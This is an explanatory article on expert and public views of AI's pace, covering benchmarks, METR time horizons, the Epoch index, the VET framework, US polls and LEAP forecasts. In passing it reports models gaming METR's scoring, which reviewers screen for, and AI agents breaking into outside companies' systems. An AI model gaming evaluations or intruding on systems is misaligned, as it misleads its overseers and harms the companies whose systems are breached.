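# Public and expert opinion on how fast AI is advancing, and why observers disagree

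## What it means to say that AI is advancing quickly

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people need intelligence for, such as writing, translating, programming or diagnosing an illness. Most of the current debate about its pace is about large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and other data. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, it and rivals such as Anthropic and Google have released new models every few months. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

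People who follow AI releases closely disagree about how fast the technology is improving. Some think it is improving so rapidly that governments and workers have only a few years to prepare. Others think the gains are modest despite the large claims made about them. A third group accepts that the gains are real but expects them to change ordinary life slowly. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use the word "progress" to mean several different things.

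### Three speeds

Capability progress is improvement in what AI systems can do. Adoption is how much people and firms use those systems. Social effect is what changes as a result, in areas such as wages, health, education and crime. *VET* (Meredith Ringel Morris, 2026), an essay on public argument about AI, makes the same distinction between technical, adoption and impact trajectories.

The three can happen years apart. Morris gives the example of self-driving cars. The technology exists, and she cites safety records better than those of human drivers, but regulation, missing infrastructure and public distrust have made the rollout much slower than people first predicted.

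AI's effects on society can also lag, even where people adopt it quickly. Morris points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest steps of a process limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, two of them spent finding a promising compound. A laboratory that uses AI to find the compound overnight would still wait eight years for patient trials and approval. Observers of the laboratory would see a dramatic change, but patients would get the drug only about two years sooner.

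### Three questions

Even when people have the same kind of speed in mind, they may be answering different questions about it. Answering "Is AI moving fast?" requires a measurement, with a unit and something to compare it with. The answer to "Is it moving faster than expected?" depends on the reference point, which is the earlier model or expectation against which a person judges the new one. Answering "Is it moving too fast?" requires a value judgement about how much change is desirable and how much a society can absorb before it gets hurt, which test scores can't settle.

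People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AI is advancing quickly. Two doctors in the same hospital might agree that this year's AI model can write good discharge letters, unlike last year's, that one ward in twenty uses it, and that patients wait as long as ever to go home. One says AI is moving fast because she is thinking of the letters, while the other says it is moving slowly because he is thinking of the patients. If they judge progress against their expectations instead, she may well call it slow and he may well call it fast, because she read bold forecasts two years ago and he expected nothing. He can also say that AI is moving too fast if he worries about errors that nobody on the ward has time to catch.

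In some real debates about AI's speed, people disagree partly because they are answering different questions. In April 2025, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* presented a debate about how suddenly AI might change the world between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. Narayanan stressed the gap between capability and adoption and expected gradual change over decades. Cotra replied that they were "asking very different questions". The date when AI has replaced every last job depends on the most cautious adopters, for example in medicine or law, whereas she was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear, especially from harmful uses that regulation does not restrain. Both answers could be right. But they also disagreed about what will happen, above all about how much warning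 the world would get, so separating the questions resolves only part of their dispute.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Evidence that AI is becoming more capable usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score models. In the simplest benchmarks, the tasks are questions with known answers, and the score is the share a model gets right. Because every model attempts the same tasks, a higher score from a later model counts as evidence of improvement.

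*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model guessing at random on four-option questions will score about 25%, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Each benchmark also covers a limited range of difficulty, so weak and middling models all score near zero on one that is too hard, while good and excellent models all score near the top on one that is too easy.

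The second condition is saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the leading models' scores are not statistically reliable and those scores are close to the highest observed. They judged nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they studied to be saturated.

To put a number on it, the team takes the five best scores and asks whether the gap between first and fifth is larger than chance would produce. The steps are these:

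1. For each of the two scores, written as a fraction s, compute s × (1 − s) and divide by the square root of the number of questions.
2. Add the two results and take the square root. This is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how far it could vary by luck.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get a ratio, R.
4. The saturation index is e raised to the power −R². It runs from 0 (the leaders are clearly apart) to 1 (nothing separates them).

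On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90% give a saturation index of about 0.78, which the team classes as high. If the fifth-best score were 80% instead, the index would fall to about 0.002.

The team chose to use the square root of the number of questions in the first step so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, but the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the band assigned to any one benchmark.

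The index also measures only how closely the top models' scores cluster, so five models stuck at 30% can produce the same high value as five models at 97%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation and warn against treating the task as solved, because a new kind of model may later pull ahead and make the benchmark useful again. Saturation also differs from human-level performance, since models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

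For the argument about pace, saturation creates a trap. On a graph, the line for a saturated benchmark goes flat. A reader may take the flat line for a slowdown in AI when the models are still improving and the test can no longer register it. (The line would also go flat if the models had really stopped, and only a harder test can show which it is.)

### The time horizon

A layperson can't tell from a benchmark score of 80% what a model could do at work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed a more intuitive unit, task length, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

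METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

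Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task, and its odds of success double whenever the task gets half as long. Its odds are then two to one (67%) on a two-hour task and four to one (80%) on a one-hour task. The model therefore has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; when models succeed, they usually finish several times faster. The result does not show that a model can do half of everyone's four-hour tasks, because METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human timings come from people new to the task, who are slower than a professional who already knows the project. METR also found that models did worse on messier work.

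In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors said he thought many readers were overstating the precision of the measurements and drawing conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. For one leading model, the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Some work is worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR does not have the tasks to measure horizons at that level. The 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve, and better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. He still defended the measure for its main purpose, estimating how fast models improve on software and research tasks over several years, where errors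 that would ruin a comparison between two neighbouring models matter much less.

METR's tasks can run out as well. Its page now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. No single benchmark can therefore track progress for long. To address this, Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

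The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. If enough pupils sat both an easy paper and a hard one, examiners can work out how much harder the second was and put everybody on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for AI models:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the benchmark with the gentle slope and about 13 on the steep one. The steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but it saturates sooner.

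Epoch's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores, and gives an uncertainty range for each. A model needs at least four scores that are neither very low nor very high to be included. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Those anchors are arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it is built from. Developers can tune a model to score well on popular tests, and a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it excels in its own field. More fundamentally, the index assumes that capability is a single number. Ho and colleagues, whose paper supplied the basis for the index, concede that this is "of course not the case". In their data, Anthropic's models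 did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

How fast AI appears to be advancing also depends on the unit, as the ECI and the time horizon illustrate. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that relation holds, a model series that gains five points every year will appear as a straight line on a graph of the ECI and as a steepening curve on a graph of the time horizon. Observers may therefore disagree about whether progress is steady or exponential even when they are looking at the same models.

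All of these instruments measure capability. They contain nothing about how many people use AI or what it does to them.

### The VET framework

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published VET in June 2026 to help the public examine claims about AI. She sorts those claims along the three dimensions that give VET its name. Valence is how good or bad the speaker takes AI to be. Effectiveness is how capable and reliable the speaker thinks it is. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects it to move, on all three of the speeds above. From these she derives four stances she finds in American media, and notes that attitudes in China, Europe and the Global South can be quite different.

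| Morris's label | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Some of the people she cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman (head of OpenAI), Dario Amodei (head of Anthropic) |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky (founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Geoffrey Hinton (Nobel laureate) |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender (linguist), Alex Hanna (sociologist), Gary Marcus (psychologist) |
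| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow, above all in adoption and impact | Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (computer scientists), Rodney Brooks (roboticist) |

The table is most useful for showing how similar its top two rows are. The people Morris classes under Hype and those she classes under Doom agree that AI is powerful and improving quickly, but disagree about whether this is good. A warning of catastrophe and a promise of abundance therefore reflect the same view of how fast AI is improving.

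The labels fit statements better than people. Morris's examples of Hype come from Altman and Amodei, but both also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which she discusses under Doom. The framework also doesn't cover whether AI is moving faster than people expected, only how fast they think it is moving.

Morris states that the essay is her own opinion. She argues that all four stances exaggerate something, and that Denial and Normalcy underrate the technology. The label "Denial" already implies that judgment, since being in denial means refusing to accept something true.

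Two of the people Morris puts there had already rejected such labels in replies to other writers before her essay appeared. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to the journalist Casey Newton, Marcus wrote "Of course AI is real". He expects human-level AI to arrive, though not soon and not from language models alone, and he considers existing models overrated and dangerous. Morris thinks such claims are hard to reconcile, because if AI works badly, there seems to be little reason to fear that it will spread too quickly. Under her own division of trajectory, however, a person can consistently hold that capability is improving slowly while firms adopt unreliable systems too fast. Much of the harm Marcus describes, from propaganda to discrimination in hiring, does not require highly capable AI.

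In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) rejects the idea that the conversation should be about how well AI works or how soon it will arrive. She wants it to be about the companies that build these systems and the harm they do to workers, artists and the public, so her position does not fit naturally on a scale from slow to fast progress. She was answering the AI executive Louis Rosenberg, who had written of "AI denialism", and the business professor Ethan Mollick. She argues that the term lets promoters of AI dismiss their opponents as frightened or ill-informed.

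## What the public and expert panels say about the pace

US pollsters ask people whether AI is moving too fast and, less often, whether it is moving faster than they expected. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, experts, practised forecasters and ordinary Americans predict what AI will be able to do and by when. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but the members of the public on LEAP forecast slower progress than the experts do.

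### Is AI moving too fast?

In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The polling firm YouGov got a higher figure of 71% in early May (*Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026). It found 65% three weeks later and 63% in late July (YouGov, 2026). The most recent figure, 64%, comes from a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, summarised in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

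The two lowest figures both date from January. A Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share at 59%. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 8,559 people through online panels, put it at 57%.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people who chose one of the three |
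|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, from RealClearPolling | January | Voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 1,559 adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

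YouGov's figure for "too fast" fell by six points during May, probably because the answer options changed rather than people's opinions. The three answers in the first poll add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say they were unsure. In the second poll, 12% chose none of the three. Among those who did choose one, the share saying "too fast" rose from 71% to 74%, which is well within sampling error.

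Pew's and AP-NORC's headline figures are almost identical, but they differ by ten points once unsure respondents are left out. Opinion may have softened between February and September, or people without a firm view may have said "not sure" to Pew and picked a middling answer for AP-NORC. Only a pollster who repeats the same question to the same kind of sample can separate those explanations. YouGov's June and July polls come closest to that, and their results barely differ.

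In each of these polls, a majority said AI was moving too fast and fewer than one in ten said it was moving too slowly, but the polls don't establish whether opinion is changing. AP-NORC's result was close to Pew's from February, even though its interviews took place after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems and some heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown.

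Question wording can change these numbers more than events do. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters that offered only two options, careful development to manage risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful option. A month later, when Fox News offered "the right pace" as an answer, 59% said AI was moving too quickly. Some voters evidently favour careful development and think the present pace is careful enough.

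The complaint also predates most of the technology now in use. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* covers an August 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The question differs from those in later surveys, so the figures don't show a trend. But if roughly seven in ten people already wanted a slower pace when the models were far weaker, then "too fast" is a poor gauge of how fast capability is improving, because it expresses a discomfort that people may feel at many different speeds.

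In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults conducted on 16–18 September, most people preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to halt it altogether. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows down too.

A person can also think AI is advancing fast and not mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico who thinks AI "progresses fast on its own" once it gets going but says the speed doesn't really bother her. A pollster who asks only whether AI is moving too fast would group her with someone who thinks it is barely moving.

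### Party and age

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast, but the gap varies a good deal from poll to poll.

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Faster than expected? | 58% | 51% | 7 |
| YouGov, early May | Too fast? | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, late May | Too fast? | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, July | Too fast? | 68% | 56% | 12 |
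| AP-NORC, September, from Labow | Too fast? | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Much of the variation in the last column, including the parties' apparent move apart over the summer, could be chance. A typical YouGov poll includes about 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans. On a rough calculation, sampling error alone can shift the gap between groups of that size by about eight points either way, so YouGov's gaps of 9, 5 and 12 points could all have appeared without any change in opinion.

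Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between AP-NORC's 22-point partisan gap and YouGov's 5-point gap. But the polls differed in pollster, wording and recruitment method as well as month. AP-NORC interviews a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, whereas YouGov uses a panel of volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. Pollsters may also differ in whether they count independents who lean towards a party as members of it. A second AP-NORC poll with the same question would be much better evidence of polarisation than any comparison across firms. In the CBS News poll, which finished six days before AP-NORC's started, views about AI did not closely follow partisanship, although those views concerned its risks and benefits more broadly.

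The 7-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on expectations measures whether AI's speed surprised them, not whether they approve of it. A Democrat who is surprised by the speed may still welcome it. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

Polls differ on whether younger or older adults are more likely to think AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's early May poll, 64% of adults under 30 said it was, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found the opposite pattern, with 70% of under-30s and 60% of people aged 60 and over saying so, according to Pointer (2026), *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*.

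In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters under 30 were already more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace, so a change of mind among young people over the summer may not explain why the surveys disagree. Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file. The other survey with random selection found a similar age pattern, while the survey of volunteers found the opposite. Young people who sign up for online polls may be more comfortable with AI than other young people, but this is only a guess because the three surveys worded their questions differently.

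Other surveys give some support to the AP-NORC pattern. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes younger adults as deeply sceptical of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. But that is a judgement about AI's value, which a person could hold at any pace of development.

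### Is AI moving faster than people expected?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19–23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. It found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast.

AI's progress had surprised about six times as many people as it had disappointed. People who think progress has been slower than advertised are a small minority of the public, though they may be prominent among commentators.

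The surprise is spread quite evenly. Among both the youngest adults and the baby boomers, 54% said "faster", as did 53% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates. The clearest divide was between women (56%) and men (45%), a larger difference than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size.

When people say AI is advancing faster than they expected, their answer doesn't show what they had expected. A respondent who expected chatbots to remain a toy and one who expected them to take ten years to write working software would both say "faster". Respondents also have to recall their expectations, perhaps years later, and may misremember them to fit what happened.

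The question also left "AI development" undefined. A majority of Americans said its pace surprised them, but other answers suggest that many people were not thinking of changes in their own lives. Only 21% said AI affected their daily lives a lot, and 17% said it did not affect them at all. Quinnipiac reported that these figures had hardly changed since April 2025, even though the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same period.

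### Evidence from outside the United States

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey that asked adults in Sweden whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, how soon. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 completed the questionnaire.

Only 28.4% of the Swedes surveyed thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and those who did tended to think it was more than 20 years away. But 82.6% expected AI to lead to major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years.

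More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that match people at every job. Taken literally, that is odd, since a superintelligent machine should be able to do most jobs, and it is a reason to treat all such percentages with care. Respondents may have read "all types of jobs" as including physical and caring work, and thought of the superintelligent machine as a computer that outwits people but can't do that kind of work.

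Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents by their pattern of answers into optimists (46.7%), an ambivalent group who expected both benefits and serious harm (42.2%), and sceptics who expected little of either (11.2%). People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics. Self-rated knowledge did not reliably distinguish optimists from the ambivalent group, so in this sample it was associated more with expecting AI to have large effects than with expecting those effects to be good.

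The Swedish and American results are only loosely comparable. Swedish respondents answered questions about what would happen rather than whether the pace was right. They also answered nearly two years before most of the American polls, so they had not seen the models that surprised Quinnipiac's respondents.

### How LEAP works, and the dispute over its first wave

LEAP is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in the summer of 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes three groups who answer the same questions: experts (AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry), superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. At launch the panel had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many in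 the public group were keen participants in earlier research, and the institute weights that group's answers to match the American population.

Unlike ordinary pollsters, the institute mostly asks for forecasts that can later be checked. A question about 2030 therefore needs a rule for deciding the answer when that year comes, and such a rule is hard to write for "progress". An early attempt to solve this problem drew criticism.

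In the first wave, panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute at first reported those figures as the experts' probabilities for each scenario.

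*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an essay from November 2025, raised two objections, the first being that the survey's "slow" scenario wasn't slow. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view. The worry is that the label anchors panelists, because a person who sees an ambitious future described as "slow" may raise their idea of what is normal.

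The second objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that 30% of the panel in 2030 will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 30%, though only the second thinks a majority might choose "rapid".

A co-author of the LEAP report replied on the same page in a personal capacity. The co-author wrote that "best matching" allows a panelist who expects stagnation to choose "slow" as the nearest option, and that adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some panelists, the co-author added, thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Asking for predictions about other panelists also gave the institute something it could score, and so a way to reward accuracy.

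That is a fair defence of the format, but it doesn't resolve the concern about anchoring. The essay points out that the institute would have to try at least two versions of the question to find out how much the framing mattered. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events beside it.

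The institute conceded the second objection and, by 2 December 2025, had rewritten the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. It changed only the description of the result, not the design of the question. Citations of "a 23% chance of rapid progress" from the first wave rely on the withdrawn version.

### What LEAP's panelists forecast in spring 2026

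The Forecasting Research Institute ran its eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was when METR's 80% time horizon, the stricter version of its task-length measure, would reach eight hours on software tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

METR's measurements will resolve this question, so panelists don't have to guess how others will vote, as they did with the first wave's scenarios. But the question covers only software tasks, and a person who answers 2037 may be thinking of everyday work rather than METR's well-specified tasks.

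The three groups were much closer over a shorter period. Asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, superforecasters gave a median of 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. The figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so even the public expected it to double in about eight months. (Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year.)

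These two sets of answers do not fit together well. If the horizon doubled every eight months, as the public's forecast for 2026 implies, it would go from three hours to eight by about the end of 2027. The public's median forecast for eight hours was 2037, ten years later, which would require each doubling after 2026 to take around seven years. The experts' and superforecasters' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one.

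The change from eight months to seven years is abrupt, even though a median year is not a trend line and a sensible forecaster allows for the chance that progress stalls. People may forecast the next few months from the latest figure but rely on a general sense that big technical changes take decades for anything further off. The public disagrees with experts mostly about the 2030s and hardly at all about 2026.

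LEAP has also asked panelists twice about AI's effect on society, using forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change the world. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists divide their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute averages their answers.

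| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' answers started close to the public's and moved towards the experts'. Over nine months, their gap with the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 of a level, while their gap with the experts halved. Their most common answer changed from a technology of the decade in the summer to a technology of the century by the spring.

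Most participants who answered both times did not change their forecasts much. Of these participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. The average change of 0.39 on a ten-level scale is hard to translate into anything concrete.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

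The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so a news report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. Multiplying the two medians gives a fairer, though rough, estimate of a 40% chance by 2050. The definition of AGI is also demanding. A system that surpassed nearly every lawyer and programmer but failed at one desk job would not qualify. A panelist can therefore consistently expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI to arrive two decades later.

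### Why a public that finds AI too fast also forecasts slower progress

The American public may underestimate the pace of AI and still want it to slow down. Calling the pace "too fast" is a judgment about what a person is willing to accept, not a forecast of what the pace will be. Similarly, a woman who lives beside a school may guess that cars pass at 30 miles an hour when they are going 40, and still want them to slow down.

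The public's limit is probably lower than the experts' because the public expects less good from AI, and people who expect little benefit have little reason to put up with disruption, even when it comes slowly. In LEAP's eighth wave, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Similarly, 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 72.7% of experts. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans also said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

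Forecasts also depend on where people think AI stands now. Two people who agree about its speed will forecast different dates for the same milestone if one of them thinks AI has much further to go. In a late May YouGov poll, 43% of Americans said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. A small survey suggests that specialists rate current AI more highly, at least on some abilities. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, questioned 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Of the public, 74% were strongly convinced that AI models cannot be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. The sample came from mailing lists and social media, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and creativity is partly a matter of definition.

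The Quinnipiac result is harder to reconcile with the public's forecasts. Half the public has found AI advancing faster than expected, yet the public's average on the impact scale moved by only 0.07, while the superforecasters' forecasts rose. This may be partly because the scale measures effects, and people who notice better chatbots but little change in their own lives have no obvious reason to revise their view of what AI will do to society. That doesn't explain the 2037 forecast, which is about capability alone. The two surveys also questioned different people, so the Americans whom AI has surprised may not be the ones who expect it to slow down.

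## The case that progress is fast and widely underestimated

Some researchers think even LEAP's experts expect too little of AI. They point out that capability has grown for years on several measures, and has grown faster since 2024. Many also say that AI now does enough AI research to speed up its own development, mostly inside companies, where outsiders can't see it.

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI and METR, which test models that other organisations build. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, uses such measurements to project when AI might automate its own development. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures about themselves, and they profit if customers and investors believe that their models are improving quickly. METR is not fully independent of the companies either. METR (2026) took no payment for evaluating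 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

### How fast task length has grown

METR estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, the most its tasks could reliably measure. An increase from four minutes to 16 hours is 240-fold, or nearly eight doublings. Over about three years, that averages one doubling every four and a half to five months, or faster if the true horizon is longer than 16 hours.

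Estimates of the current rate vary a good deal. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January with more tasks and got doubling times of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes four months.

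Much of the variation in estimates of the doubling time comes from the choice of starting date, and METR's January table includes both 89 days and 196 days. Growth was slower before 2024, so a trend line that starts in 2019 includes those slower years. A line that starts in 2024 fits recent models better but uses fewer of them, so one unusual result can change its slope more. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024 and estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40%, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

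These differences matter because growth compounds. Over a year, the growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings, which is 12 divided by the doubling time in months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 3.3 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 8 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times | 17 hours |

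If the horizon doubles every four months, a one-hour horizon grows to eight hours after one year and 64 hours, or eight working days, after two. With a seven-month doubling time, it reaches only about 11 hours after two years.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual estimates behind it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, which the original calculation treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time. But METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, in which case its timings for those tasks would be too short and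 recent growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always take the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. This makes some of the early growth after GPT-4 less impressive, but not the later growth from 30 minutes to 16 hours.

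### The rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch, the frontier ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. On a later page, Epoch gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The figures of 8 and 6 differ partly because the first covers the period before April 2024, while the second covers non-reasoning models, which companies continued to release into 2025.

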